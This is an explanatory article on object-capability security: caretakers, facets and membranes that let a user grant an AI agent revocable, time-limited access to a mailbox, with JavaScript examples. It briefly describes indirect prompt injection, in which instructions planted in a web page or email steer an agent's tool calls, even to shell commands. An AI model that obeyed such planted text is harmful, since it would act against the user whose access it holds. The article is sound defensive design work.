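# Revocable forwarders, caretakers and membranes for time-limited AI agent permissions

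## References as permissions, and why a plain one never expires

Access control determines which programs may use which files, devices and services. Mainstream operating systems base it on identity. Each file has a list of the accounts that may read or write it, and a program runs with the rights of the person who started it. Object-capability security uses references instead of these lists. A program can use something only if it holds a reference to it, and the reference is all the permission it needs. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn published the original model in 1966, and engineers have since built operating systems (KeyKOS, seL4) and programming languages (E, Joe-E) around it.

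In a system where references act as permissions, a program can easily grant access by passing another program a reference, but taking that access back is harder. The usual remedy is to pass an intermediary instead of the original reference. This can be a caretaker, which is a forwarder that can be cut off, or a membrane, which wraps everything reached through a grant. The caretaker dates back to 1974, and it has a new use now that people give AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions, temporary access to mailboxes, code repositories and payment tools.

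### Objects, messages and references

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use an idealised version of the 1966 model. Each object combines code with state, which is a collection of references to other objects. An object can affect the world outside itself only by sending messages along references it holds, and a message can carry further references as arguments. While reacting to a message, an object can use only the references in that message, those in its own state, and any constants in its code. Miller and Shapiro follow the field's custom of giving programs human names, so Alice, Bob and Carol are pieces of software here.

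In this model, a reference identifies an object, permits its use and provides the means of using it, and these functions can't be separated. A capability is a reference to anything other than plain data. References protect everything except data such as numbers and strings, which has to be protected by secrecy because a program that can work out which number it wants, "whether 3 or your private key", already has it.

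An object can come to hold a reference in four ways:

- Initial conditions: the reference was already in place when the system started.
- Creation: an object that makes a new object receives the only reference to it.
- Endowment: the creator builds some of its own references into the new object's starting state.
- Introduction: Alice, who holds references to both Bob and Carol, sends Bob a message with Carol in it, which programmers write as `bob.foo(carol)`.

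Access spreads in a running system through introduction, which requires Alice to hold both references and choose to send the message. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), a primer for programmers, adds that neither Bob nor Carol can make the transfer happen without her.

The list has no entry for looking an object up by name or guessing its address. Miller and Shapiro summarize this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no reference runs between two groups of objects, and no third party holds references into both, the groups stay separate permanently because nothing can pass a reference from one to the other. An analyst can therefore start at an untrusted program, follow the references outwards, and get an upper limit on what the program could ever touch, without reading its code. The limit is cautious, so it rules some objects out with certainty but shows only that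 the program might reach the others.

All of this depends on what the programming language forbids. C++ lets a program turn an integer into a pointer, so it can forge a reference to any address. Java does not allow that, but its global variables let two objects communicate when neither holds a reference to the other, so Miller and Shapiro exclude it from the model. An object-capability language is roughly an ordinary object-oriented language that prevents both.

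### A file name and an open file

Two Unix commands that both copy a file show the difference in practice. The example is Miller and Shapiro's. In the first command,

`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

the shell gives the program `cp` two strings. A string is only a name, so `cp` has to open the files itself, and to do that for any pair of names a user might type it needs the power to read and write every file the user can read and write. Nobody has been careless here. Given this way of passing arguments, the least that `cp` can manage with is everything. In the second command,

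`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

the shell opens both files first and hands `cat` the open files, as entries in a table private to that one process. Those two entries are all that `cat` needs. On a normal Unix system it still runs with the user's full rights, but an operating system could strip those rights away and the copy would come out the same. With `cp` it could not.

Passing names has a second problem, which Habitat Chronicles illustrates with a story about Norm Hardy's time at a company that rented out time on shared computers. The company's FORTRAN compiler had permission to write to the billing file, where it recorded each customer's usage. It also wrote its output to any file the customer named. When one customer named the billing file, the system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy called this the confused deputy, meaning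 a program that acts for two parties and cannot distinguish whose permission it is using for which job. Permissions that a program gets from its surroundings, and that take effect whenever it uses the right name, are called ambient authority. If the operators had given the compiler an open reference to the billing file, and the customer had supplied an open reference for the output, the trick would have failed because the customer had no reference to the billing file to supply.

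### Permission and authority

A program's permissions cover what it may invoke directly. Its authority is wider and includes every effect it can cause, directly or through others. Suppose a program called Alice may read `/etc/passwd`, the file where Unix keeps its user accounts, and another called Bob may not. If Alice reads the file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it, though his permissions haven't changed. He has that authority because Alice can read the file, can send him messages, and is written to send him the text. A table of permissions doesn't include that last condition, because it depends on Alice's code.

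An intermediary can also limit authority. On a typical Unix system, an ordinary user has no permission to alter `/etc/passwd` but may run the `passwd` command, which does have that permission. This gives the user authority to change only her own password. Habitat Chronicles points out that the command could delete the whole file, but the user has no authority to do so because the command's code provides no way to request it.

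Anyone who looks only at the arrangement of permissions must assume that Alice and `passwd` pass on everything they can. Miller and Shapiro complain that thirty years of formal security research did this, treating every program as hostile and leaving out the programs that exist to enforce a policy. They blame the omission for several published "proofs" that capability systems cannot do things, including revocation, that working capability systems were already doing.

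The principle of least authority holds that a program should have only the authority its job requires. Miller and Shapiro's example is Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save one file, but in practice can also read the user's email and sell it. They find it unclear whether the older and better-known phrase "least privilege" meant least permission or least authority. Cutting a program's permissions is of limited use if another program will do the forbidden thing on request. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) attributes the excess authority to ordinary programming practice, which grants too much for the sake of functionality, and argues that a separate security layer cannot correct this because it has no information about what the least authority would be.

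### What Bob gets when Alice passes him Carol

Object capabilities are good at controlling who initially gets access, but at first sight they are bad at limiting how much access someone gets and how long it lasts. Miller and Shapiro write that when Alice sends `bob.foo(carol)`, she gives Bob "unconditional, full, and perpetual access" to Carol.

Each adjective follows from the model. The access is unconditional because a reference sets no limits on when or why Bob can use it. It is full because Bob can send Carol any message she understands. The model has no read-only flag, so a programmer who wants to give read-only access to a file has to make a second object, called a facet, that answers only read requests, and hand that out. The access is perpetual because Bob keeps the reference in his own private state. The privacy that stops Alice from stealing Bob's other references also stops her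 from taking this one back. Miller and Shapiro accept this consequence because a rule that removed rights Bob already holds would violate his security. Bob can also introduce Carol to anyone he has a reference to, without Alice's knowledge.

Access control lists look better here, since the owner of a file can delete a name from the list. Miller and Shapiro quote a critical paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell, which describes capability systems as an extreme "where delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Habitat Chronicles concedes that nobody can say for certain who holds a given capability, but replies that lists are no better because people share passwords. An assistant who logs in with the boss's password appears on no list, gets all of the boss's access, and is logged as the boss. That is a fair answer about knowing who has access, but it doesn't help Alice end Bob's access.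 To do that, she has to plan ahead and give Bob something other than a direct reference to Carol.

### Agents and their sessions

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes AI agents as large language models combined with tools, credentials and an objective. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes a coding agent's loop, and other agents work in much the same way. The model reads the transcript so far and proposes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the call and adds the result to the transcript, and the model reads again. The model produces only text, so the harness holds every real permission. Like `cp` or Hardy's compiler, the harness has the user's privileges, and the model picks the names on which it uses them. The model's choices depend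 on everything it has read, including any instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page or an email, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

Access also tends to outlast its purpose. An agent's credentials often stay valid for an entire session, according to Suresh and Gao (2026) in *AgentCap*. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for access that remains open after the subtask that justified it has finished. His example is an agent that has to copy a timeout setting from one source file into a second. The agent needs the second file only until the tests pass, but a fixed list of allowed files would keep it accessible for the whole run. Broad access makes the problem worse. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an argument for capabilities by the security vendor Semgrep, notes that an agent connected to several tool servers has the powers of all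 of them, so text planted in an email can trigger a shell command. A time limit would only partly solve this because, as Suresh and Gao note, an expiry date cannot distinguish the user's call from an attacker's call made within the same period.

### Alice's mailbox

Suppose Alice needs to move a meeting. At two o'clock she gives an agent access to her mailbox so that it can write to the other participants, agree on a new time and confirm it. She expects the job to be done by four. The agent only needs to read the messages in one thread and reply to the people in it.

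She probably can't grant just that. Many services let outside software in through OAuth, a standard under which the user approves a request on a web page and the software receives a token in place of her password. These are typically bearer tokens, which work for whoever has them. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) objects that a token's scopes name kinds of operation, such as reading mail, but not the particular message or recipient the task involves. *OAuthHub* (2026) reports that Uber has to ask Gmail users for permission to read all their emails and settings in order to get flight dates from confirmation emails, and that Zoom's link to Google Calendar requires the right to edit, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can access. Alice may also not have thought of her typed request as granting anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it implicit delegation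 when the system infers authority from an instruction or from the session, and prefers an explicit grant with a stated scope.

Suppose Alice's mail service follows the object model, and she passes the agent's harness a plain reference to her mailbox. The harness searches the mailbox and gets back messages, each an object with its own reference. One message, in the thread about the meeting, has a draft contract attached. The harness requests the attachment and gets another object, which has an operation that creates a sharing link. One participant has written that he cannot open the file, so the agent creates a link and emails it to him.

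By four o'clock the meeting has been rescheduled, but the harness still has a reference to the mailbox. Nothing in the permission model takes a plain reference away, so the harness can search the mailbox again at five, or next month, if the language model proposes it. Even if Alice had arranged for the mailbox reference to stop working, the harness would still have access to the message and the contract, because its references to them point directly to those objects and no longer pass through the mailbox.

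The link is a string, so it is data in Miller and Shapiro's sense. If the mail service opens the file for anyone who presents the link, the participant can give access to people who never held a reference to anything of Alice's by forwarding it to them. Tracing references from her mailbox would not find these people, and the link keeps working after the agent is cut off.

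## The caretaker, a forwarder that can be cut off

Alice can give Bob access to Carol and keep the power to end it. She makes a small object that forwards messages to Carol, gives Bob that object instead of a direct reference to Carol, and keeps a second object that can stop the forwarding. Miller and Shapiro credit the pattern to Redell's 1974 thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, but Redell describes caretakers as a standard "escape hatch" that most protection systems already had, and soon turns to their faults.

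Miller and Shapiro give their version in E. In JavaScript it takes a dozen lines:

```js
function makeCaretaker(target) {
  const forwarder = {
    send(verb, ...args) {
      if (target === null) throw new Error("revoked");
      return target[verb](...args);
    }
  };
  const revoker = {
    revoke() { target = null; }
  };
  return { forwarder, revoker };
}
```

The two inner objects share the variable `target`, and no code outside `makeCaretaker` can read or change it. Because `send` takes the name of an operation and a list of arguments, the same code works for any target. In E, an object can also catch every message for which it has no method, so Bob can write an ordinary `carol2.add(3)`, as if he were calling Carol. Production code should also freeze both objects, because otherwise Bob could replace `send` with his own function and intercept the calls of anyone else who uses the same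 forwarder. Miller freezes them with a helper function in *Expressing Security Constraints using capabilities*.

Instead of `bob.foo(carol)`, Alice now writes:

```js
const { forwarder: carol2, revoker } = makeCaretaker(carol);
bob.foo(carol2);
```

Suppose Carol keeps a running total. Bob calls `carol2.send("add", 3)`. The forwarder reads `target`, which refers to Carol, calls `carol.add(3)` and returns the result. Later Alice calls `revoker.revoke()`, which sets `target` to null. When Bob repeats his call, his reference to the forwarder still works and the forwarder still runs, but `target` is now null, so the forwarder throws an error without calling Carol.

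If Bob had passed his access on to another program, Ted, Ted has lost it too, even if Alice doesn't know that Ted exists. Bob only had the forwarder, so that was all he could pass on.

The revoker is itself a capability, so Alice can hand it to someone else. In Redell's example, the owner of a rented object lets a collection agency cut off a customer for not paying, and can later dismiss the agency. With caretakers, the owner would give the agency a forwarder to the revoker and keep a second revoker that cuts off that forwarder.

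In Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006), the revoker is a switch with `enable` and `disable`, and the forwarder checks a true-or-false variable instead of losing its target. Alice can then suspend Bob's access and restore it without sending him anything new. Redell had also thought restoration might be useful, for instance when debugging the locks in a database shared by several processes. For a grant that should end permanently, setting the target to null is safer, because nobody can undo it by getting hold of the revoker.

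### The argument that capabilities cannot be revoked

The claim that a capability system cannot take access back has a long life in the security literature. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call it the Irrevocability Myth and trace it to two facts that, put together, seem to settle the matter:

1. Once Bob holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even the program that created Carol.
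2. A capability is enough by itself to get access. Nothing checks again, at the time of use, whether Bob ought to have it.
3. So anyone who has ever had access to Carol keeps it for as long as he likes.

Miller and colleagues accept the first two statements. The third follows only if Bob holds a capability to Carol, but with a caretaker he holds a capability to the forwarder. Bob has the same permission to call the forwarder before and after the revocation. He loses his authority over Carol, which always depended on the forwarder's code and on what was in `target`.

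Miller and colleagues blame a metaphor for the fact that competent researchers missed this for so long. Textbooks often compare capabilities to keys, which people copy, pass around and use to open doors. In this metaphor, only people hold keys. Nobody can build a door that holds a key to a second door and opens it on request, so a forwarder can't exist and the myth is true. In the object model, anything that can receive a message can also hold references, so the forwarder can be a resource to Bob and a client of Carol.

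Miller and Shapiro say that the critical paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell, quoted in the previous section, examined only permissions, and that by that measure revocation changes nothing. Miller and Shapiro add that none of the writers they know of who declared revocation impossible had found a flaw in Redell's reasoning. Miller and colleagues also point to CAP-III, a system that implemented Redell's method.

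The critics are still partly right, because a caretaker works only for grants that Alice planned to be revocable. If she gave Bob a direct reference to Carol on Monday, no forwarder she makes on Tuesday can revoke it, whereas the owner of an access list can remove Bob without having prepared for it. Redell faced the same objection to a design of his own, which also made the grantor decide in advance. He advised making a grant revocable whenever there is any doubt about the recipient, reasoning that partial trust often rests on incomplete knowledge and may well change. Following this advice would mean putting a caretaker around nearly every grant to a program that someone else wrote.

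### Who can reach Carol

Miller and Shapiro report another difficulty, which comes from a 1984 paper by Karger and Herbert. A security officer investigating an incident needs to know who has access to the compromised object, so Karger and Herbert proposed giving the officer a list of every program with permission to use it. If the object is Carol, the list shows Alice and the forwarder but not Bob, who has been using Carol through the forwarder. By following the principle of least authority, Alice unintentionally hid Bob from the officer.

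Miller and Shapiro blame the list. Ordinary good practice is enough to make it mislead the officer, even when nobody is malicious or careless. They think the problem also occurs outside capability systems. On Unix, for example, Alice can run a process that takes requests from Bob over a socket and opens a file with her own permissions, and the file's permission settings will not mention Bob.

They are right about the list, but the officer still needs an answer. She could trace references backwards from Carol through every intermediary, which would find Bob and Ted. It would also find every program that can send Alice a message, because Alice might relay requests and the search doesn't examine her code. To shorten the list, the officer has to know which intermediaries behave predictably and what they do. A caretaker is a good candidate because it is only a dozen lines of code, which she can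 read once and recognise wherever they occur. If revocation sets `target` to null, no path runs from Bob through that forwarder to Carol, so the search is enough to confirm that the grant is over. If revocation uses a switch instead, the path is still there, and the officer has to read the code and the current setting to tell that it is closed.

The officer can stop the incident without a list of names, because one call to the revoker ends access for Bob, Ted and anyone else downstream. Finding out who did the damage is harder. The forwarder could log every call, but Bob and Ted use the same forwarder, so their calls look the same in the log. If Alice makes a separate caretaker for each program she deals with, the log at least shows which program's grant the call came through.

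### Facets and filters

The `if` line in the forwarder can test any condition. Testing for null limits how long Bob can use Carol, and other tests can limit which requests he can send her.

A read-only facet for a file is the simplest such filter. Miller's slides build one by making a new object with two of the file's operations, `read` and `getLength`. The slides also split a counter between two programs, giving one the operation that counts up and the other the operation that counts down. Both programs change the same number, and neither can undo its own changes.

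For Alice's meeting, a suitable facet might look like this:

```js
function makeThreadFacet(mailbox, threadId, maxReplies) {
  let sent = 0;
  return {
    read() { return mailbox.messagesIn(threadId); },
    reply(text) {
      if (sent >= maxReplies) throw new Error("limit reached");
      sent += 1;
      return mailbox.reply(threadId, String(text));
    }
  };
}
```

The agent's harness can read one thread and reply to it, up to a fixed number of times. The facet fills in the thread itself, so the harness can't pass an argument naming a different one. A facet that must accept and check an argument, such as a list of recipients, should copy the argument first and check the copy. Otherwise, an object that Bob supplies could return a permitted address when the facet reads it and a different address when the mailbox does. The call to `String` copies the reply text for this reason.

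Filters can be stacked. Alice can put a caretaker around the facet with `makeCaretaker(makeThreadFacet(mailbox, "meeting", 10))`, so the access she grants is limited in scope and she can cut it off. Miller's slides use the opposite order, with a read-only facet around a revocable file. A request has to get through every layer, so in general the holder can do only what all the layers allow.

Stacked caretakers can belong to different people. This lets anyone who passes access on take it back, as Redell wanted, not just the original owner. Bob can wrap his access in his own caretaker before passing it to Ted. He can then cut off Ted, and Alice can cut off both of them. Miller and Shapiro describe a program that wraps a reference this way because one of its own components is untrusted. The original grantor sees no difference and doesn't need to be told.

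Redell had several objections to caretakers. One was that they could be slow, since on the machines he had in mind a call into another protected program could take much longer than the memory access it was guarding. Paul Karger later suggested a hardware cache that stores where a chain of forwarders leads, and Miller and colleagues say that the capability operating systems KeyKOS and EROS use this kind of optimisation. Redell also objected that a caretaker changes what the user sees. In his system, a program used one kind of instruction to store a value in memory and another to call a program, so Bob would have to know whether he was going through a caretaker. That objection doesn't apply in a language where every use of an object is a message.

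His remaining point, that a caretaker is only a framework and someone has to decide what it should let through, still holds. If many programs share one caretaker but need different rights, it must identify each caller and look up its rights, which means the programmer has rebuilt an access-control system inside it. Redell's solution was to make several caretakers, each with its own fixed set of rights.

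### Other ways to take access back

Redell uses a small example to compare methods of revocation. With the names changed to match this report, Alice gives Bob and Dave access to Carol. Bob passes his access on to Ted, and Dave passes his on to Erin. Alice then stops trusting Bob. Bob's access should end, and so should Ted's, because it came from Bob. Dave and Erin should be unaffected.

If Alice made one caretaker for Bob and another for Dave, she gets exactly this result by revoking Bob's. The result is also correct if Dave had separately given Ted access. Ted then holds two references, and the one through Bob's caretaker has stopped working, while the one through Dave's still leads to Carol because Dave's grant still stands.

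With an access list, Alice revokes Bob's access by deleting his name, but if Ted has his own entry, it stays until someone remembers that he was added because of Bob. Redell considered letting an object's owner name the programs that should lose access, and found that no list of names could handle a Ted who had been granted access by two sources and should lose only one of the grants. Managing access is also awkward to delegate. Miller and colleagues observe that the right to change one entry usually comes with the right to change the whole list, so Alice cannot let Bob manage Ted's access without also letting him remove Dave.

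Version numbers revoke access at the object itself. Every reference carries a number, which the system compares with the object's current number at each use, so raising the current number makes all the old references stale. Redell describes a similar method, in which the owner changes the object's internal identifier and receives one new capability in return. Revoking access this way takes little work and is thorough, which suits an emergency when nobody knows who holds which references. But if Alice uses it to cut off Bob, it also cuts off Dave and Erin, and she has to issue them new references.

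An operating system can instead keep a record of which capability each copy came from. Redell calls this record a family tree and built his own design on it. Revoking a capability takes privileges away from everything below it in the tree, so Ted loses access along with Bob, while Dave and Erin keep theirs because they are on another branch. The seL4 kernel keeps such a record, and its revoke operation deletes the capabilities derived from a given one. Cohen and Jefferson's *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* describes an earlier kernel that also had its own revocation mechanism. When a kernel deletes Bob's capability, Bob loses a permission, whereas a caretaker would leave him with a valid reference to a forwarder that no longer works. Karger and Herbert's officer would find the list of permissions more useful on such a system, at least as long as nobody had added forwarders on top.

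The kernel can do this only because it keeps a record of every copy. Redell shows that without such a record, Alice has to search Bob's memory and delete the copies she finds. Bob may move his copies around while she searches, and he may already have given some to programs that she has no right to search. The kernel's record doesn't cover other machines, so the kernel cannot revoke access to a mailbox on a mail company's servers. A caretaker is ordinary application code and needs no help from the operating system. It can also check the arguments of a call, as the thread facet does, while a kernel capability typically carries a fixed set of privileges such as reading and writing.

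### Objects that get past the caretaker

A caretaker is useful only while the forwarder is Bob's only route to Carol. Redell found a way around the forwarder in an intermediate design he considered, which put the real capability in a small segment of memory and gave Bob a capability to that segment. Programs on Redell's system reached objects by following a series of steps, so Bob could stop one step early, fetch the stored capability itself, and keep a copy that later revocation would not affect. Redell fixed this with a special type of capability that the system follows on the user's behalf and never hands over.

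JavaScript hides `target` well enough that the forwarder does not expose it, but the target may expose itself. In a footnote to their code, Miller and Shapiro say that the simple caretaker depends on Alice assuming that Carol, the target, will not give her clients direct access to herself. The forwarder returns whatever Carol returns, so if Carol returns a reference to herself, Bob gets direct access that no revoker can cut off.

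This can easily happen by accident. Many programmers end a method with `return this` so that users can chain calls. Ordinary JavaScript objects also inherit `valueOf`, which returns the object itself, so the code at the start of this section already has the flaw. Bob can call `carol2.send("valueOf")` and get Carol. References can also escape through arguments. The `forEach` operation on JavaScript arrays runs a function supplied by the caller on each element, and also passes that function the array itself. If Carol is an array, Bob can supply a function that saves the reference to her. For plain JavaScript objects, a facet with a short list of permitted operations is therefore better than a forwarder that passes on any operation by name.

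Even Miller, the pattern's leading advocate, has published a caretaker that sometimes fails to cut off access. This general-purpose JavaScript version, in the appendix to his slides, copies the target's own methods onto the wrapper to make it resemble the target. The revoker then clears a variable that those methods don't use. If the target is built in the style the slides recommend, with its state hidden inside its methods, Bob can still call all of them after the revocation. The shorter version in the main part of the slides, which wraps a single function, doesn't have this fault.

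Alice's mailbox fails in another way, and here the target never hands itself over. Suppose she gives the harness a caretaker at two o'clock and revokes it at four:

```js
const { forwarder, revoker } = makeCaretaker(mailbox);

// two o'clock
const [msg] = forwarder.send("search", "meeting");

// four o'clock
revoker.revoke();

forwarder.send("search", "meeting");  // Error: revoked
msg.reply("One more thing");          // still works
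msg.attachment().createLink();        // still works
```

The forwarder passed the message object on unchanged, so the harness has the same direct reference it would have had without a caretaker, and the revoker has no effect on that reference. If the message has an operation that returns its folder, and the folder has one that returns the mailbox, the harness can regain direct access to the whole mailbox in two calls.

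The thread facet has the same weakness, even before revocation. Its `read` operation returns message objects. If a message object gives access to its folder, the harness can read whatever else is in that folder, outside the meeting thread, at half past two while the grant is still in force. The limit on replies also fails, because `msg.reply` bypasses the facet and isn't counted.

Alice can repair this particular facet by having it return only data:

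```js
read() { return mailbox.messagesIn(threadId).map(m => m.text()); }
```

Text carries no references, so the harness can only read it and has to go through the facet for everything it does to the mailbox. A caretaker is likewise sound when its target returns only numbers and strings, as it did when Carol was a running total. To check this, Alice has to look at every operation, including the errors it throws and what it passes to functions that the caller supplies.

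A mailbox that returned only text would lose most of its usefulness to a program. Alice may want the agent to open attachments, save drafts or file messages in folders. Attachments, drafts and folders are objects with operations that return more objects. She could write a facet for each kind of object, but she would have to remember to wrap every object that a facet returned. A membrane automatically wraps everything that passes through it in either direction, and cuts it all off together.

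## The membrane, which wraps everything reached through a grant

A membrane is a set of forwarders between two groups of objects. Alice starts one by wrapping a single object, such as her mailbox. Whenever a call then passes an object from one group to the other, the membrane replaces it with a forwarder. All the forwarders depend on one switch, so Alice can disconnect the groups in one step without knowing how many objects have crossed or which programs hold them.

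### The algorithm

In the pseudocode below, "inside" means the mailbox's side and "outside" means the harness's side. `makeForwarder` takes a function and returns an object that passes every call to that function. If `x` is such an object, `x.reply("Yes")` runs the function with the name `"reply"` and the argument list `["Yes"]`.

```js
function makeMembrane(target) {
  let revoked = false;
  const outward = new WeakMap();  // inside object  -> its counterpart outside
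  const inward  = new WeakMap();  // outside object -> its counterpart inside

  function cross(value, there, back) {
    if (isData(value)) return value;
    if (there.has(value)) return there.get(value);

    const forwarder = makeForwarder((verb, args) => {
      if (revoked) throw new Error("revoked");
      const passed = args.map(arg => cross(arg, back, there));
      try {
        return cross(value[verb](...passed), there, back);
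      } catch (error) {
        throw cross(error, there, back);
      }
    });

    there.set(value, forwarder);
    back.set(forwarder, value);
    return forwarder;
  }

  return {
    forwarder: cross(target, outward, inward),
    revoker: { revoke() { revoked = true; } }
  };
}
```

The function `cross` takes a value about to pass through the membrane and returns what should arrive on the other side. Its other two arguments are the table for the direction of travel and the table for the opposite direction.

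1. Numbers, strings and other plain data pass unchanged. Miller gives the reason in a comment in his own code: data "provides only irrevocable knowledge", so there is no point in wrapping it.
2. If the table already has an entry for an object, the membrane uses that entry. An object that crosses twice therefore gets the same forwarder both times, and a forwarder on its way home turns back into the object it stands for.
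3. Any other object gets a new forwarder, and the membrane records the pair in both tables.
4. When someone calls the forwarder, it checks the switch, passes the arguments through in the opposite direction, calls the real object, and passes the result back. Errors get the same treatment as results, because an error is an object and can carry references too.

Every forwarder reads the same `revoked` variable, so one assignment disables them all, including any that the harness has passed on to other programs.

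### Alice's mailbox again

The caretaker failed on the mailbox because it handed over the message object unchanged. Here is the same afternoon with a membrane:

```js
const { forwarder: box, revoker } = makeMembrane(mailbox);

// two o'clock
const results = box.search("meeting");
const msg = results.at(0);
const file = msg.attachment();
const link = file.createLink();

// four o'clock
revoker.revoke();

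box.search("meeting");        // Error: revoked
msg.reply("One more thing");  // Error: revoked
file.createLink();            // Error: revoked
```

The word "meeting" is data, so the membrane passes it in without wrapping it. The real mailbox runs the search and returns a list. The list has not crossed the membrane before, so the harness gets a forwarder to it. Calling `at(0)` on that forwarder makes the real list return a real message, and the harness gets a forwarder to the message. It gets a forwarder to the attachment in the same way. By four o'clock the harness has four forwarders and one string.

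| What the harness holds | After revoking a caretaker | After revoking a membrane |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | cut off | cut off |
| List of results | works | cut off |
| Message | works | cut off |
| Attachment | works | cut off |
| Text of the sharing link | works | works |

Revoking the caretaker leaves three of the four object references working, while revoking the membrane leaves none. If the agent had opened a thousand messages, a thousand more references would have kept working after the caretaker was revoked, but still none after the membrane was.

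The membrane also closes the accidental leaks from the previous section. When the harness calls `box.valueOf()`, the real mailbox returns itself, but the table already has an entry for it, so the harness gets back the forwarder it started with. The same thing happens if the harness goes from the message to the folder and then to the mailbox.

But until four o'clock, the harness can still make that climb and read whatever it finds on the way. The membrane in the code limits only how long the access lasts, so restricting what the agent can do in the meantime takes a further rule.

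### Why the arguments need wrapping

Since Alice is trying to protect her own objects, a programmer might wrap only the results of calls, which come out of the mailbox, and let arguments go in as they are. Suppose the programmer does this, and the mail service has a `watch` operation that tells a program about new mail. The harness passes in an object of its own, a callback, for the mailbox to call later:

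```js
const seen = [];
const listener = { notify(m) { seen.push(m); } };
box.watch(listener);
```

The mailbox now has a direct reference to the harness's listener. When a message arrives at half past two, the mailbox calls `listener.notify(m)`. That call starts inside and doesn't pass through any forwarder, so the harness receives the real message. Revoking at four doesn't stop this, because the listener is still on the mailbox's list. The harness will get a direct reference to every message that arrives that evening, and it can reach the mailbox from any of them.

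With two-way wrapping, the mailbox gets a forwarder to the listener. When the mailbox calls `notify` on that forwarder, the message is an argument, but it travels outwards, so the membrane wraps it as it would a search result. After four o'clock the call fails. The mailbox's code has to handle that failure, or one agent's expired grant could stop the mailbox from notifying its other listeners.

Sandstorm Development Group (2015) describes the same danger in the documentation for membranes in Cap'n Proto, a system for calling objects in other processes and on other machines. If Bob sends Carol a new capability in a call, or she returns one to him, they can communicate through it, and Alice cannot revoke it unless a membrane has wrapped it.

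Two-way wrapping also means that Alice doesn't have to trust the mailbox, as she must with a caretaker. Miller says that a membrane separates Bob and Carol "even if they both strive to remain connected". This holds only if they have no other way to connect, such as a global variable that both sides can write to or a second reference that the harness obtained elsewhere. Researchers have since produced machine-checked proofs about membranes, which have to state such conditions.

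### Objects on their way home

Suppose the agent files the message in a folder by calling `folder.add(msg)`. The harness has only forwarders to the folder and the message, but the real folder needs the real message. The membrane looks up the message's forwarder in its table and passes the original to the folder.

Miller's published code omits this lookup. It wraps every object that crosses in either direction, even one returning to the side it came from, so the folder would store a forwarder to a forwarder to the message. Everything would look normal until Alice revoked the grant, and then she couldn't open the message in her own folder. Miller presents the code as a simplification that is secure but "not yet practically efficient", and it is enough to separate the two sides.

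Edward Yang explains in his blog post *What is a membrane?* that unwrapping skips the security checks, which is acceptable because only objects on the same side as the original can get at it once it is unwrapped. The harness therefore never receives the unwrapped original.

Sandstorm Development Group warns that if Bob gets a capability from Carol and later sends it back to her, unwrapping gives her the original, which Alice's revocation will not affect. Bob can therefore create lasting connections among Carol's own objects. The documentation calls this the right behaviour for most purposes, because many interfaces need to recognise their own objects when a client hands them back. Revoking the membrane therefore ends the agent's access to Alice's mailbox but does not undo what the agent has arranged there. A message that the agent moved stays where it is, and if the agent passed a draft to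 the mail service's scheduler, the service will still send it.

The tables also determine what counts as one membrane. If Alice puts her mailbox in one membrane and her calendar in another, and the agent attaches a message to a calendar entry, the calendar's membrane has no record of the message's forwarder. It treats the forwarder as one of the agent's own objects and wraps it again. The entry then loses its attachment when Alice revokes either grant. For the two services to share objects properly, she has to put both in the same membrane, and then she can only revoke them together. In Cap'n Proto, a programmer makes this choice explicitly by supplying a policy object when creating a membrane, and the system treats two membranes with the same policy object as one.

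### Where the pattern came from

Yang's post traces membranes to a figure in Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, containing about thirty lines of E. Miller thanks Marc Stiegler for the example. In a comment under the post, Miller says that he coined the term but did not invent the concept, and cites Susan Rajunas's 1989 report on KeySAFE, a security design for the KeyKOS operating system. He also agrees with another reader that researchers working on programming-language contracts had developed a closely related idea at about the same time. A contract checks what goes into a function and what comes out. If an argument is itself a function, the contract system can't check its behaviour in advance, so it has to wrap the function and check each later call.

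Miller proposed membranes on the E mailing list in January 2003 as a way to make revocation general. In *Capability confinement by membranes*, Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy (2005) reported that nobody had yet published a detailed design or an implementation. Their membranes, for the programming language Oz, take only their name from a feature of the Kell calculus, a mathematical model of concurrent programs.

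An Oz membrane is a context in which code runs, with a set of values that the code may use. It does not wrap anything. A program can create a membrane, export a value into its set, or execute a procedure inside it. Code in the membrane may hold a reference to the file system but cannot use it unless someone has exported the file system into that membrane. A programmer who wants to run an untrusted procedure can check the exports, which is easier in a large program than following every reference the procedure might reach.

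The drawback is that a reference no longer carries its own permission. Jaradin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes confused deputies possible again, and they recommend their membranes only as a fall-back to careful distribution of references. They note that wrapper membranes avoid the problem because a forwarder and its target are different references, so a deputy that has access to the target won't mistake one for the other. They also found that an attacker could stop a caretaker's revoker from working by confining it in an Oz membrane without access to the other values it needs. They propose that the program check that it has everything it needs before it does anything that depends on being able to revoke.

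### JavaScript and frozen properties

E objects do little except receive messages, so a membrane in E only has to intercept calls. JavaScript programs can also read, change, list and delete an object's properties, or forbid further changes. Van Cutsem and Miller (2012), in *On the design of the ECMAScript Reflection API*, point out that Mozilla's engine could already catch calls to missing methods, but a wrapper built that way would appear empty to a program that listed its properties. They describe a new kind of object, the proxy, which has a target and a handler. The handler contains functions called traps. When a program performs an operation on the proxy, the engine runs the matching trap, or applies the operation directly to the target if the handler has no trap for it. Their draft lists fifteen operations that a handler can trap.

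Proxies conflict with another feature of the language. JavaScript lets a programmer freeze an object, which fixes the values of its properties permanently. Suppose the mail service freezes its messages, as a careful programmer would:

```js
const message = Object.freeze({ attachment: contract });
```

The harness reads `msg.attachment` through a membrane whose proxies have the real objects as their targets. The trap correctly returns a forwarder. But the target's `attachment` property is frozen with the value `contract`, and the forwarder is a different object, so the engine throws an error. Returning `contract` would avoid the error but leak the object the membrane is supposed to protect.

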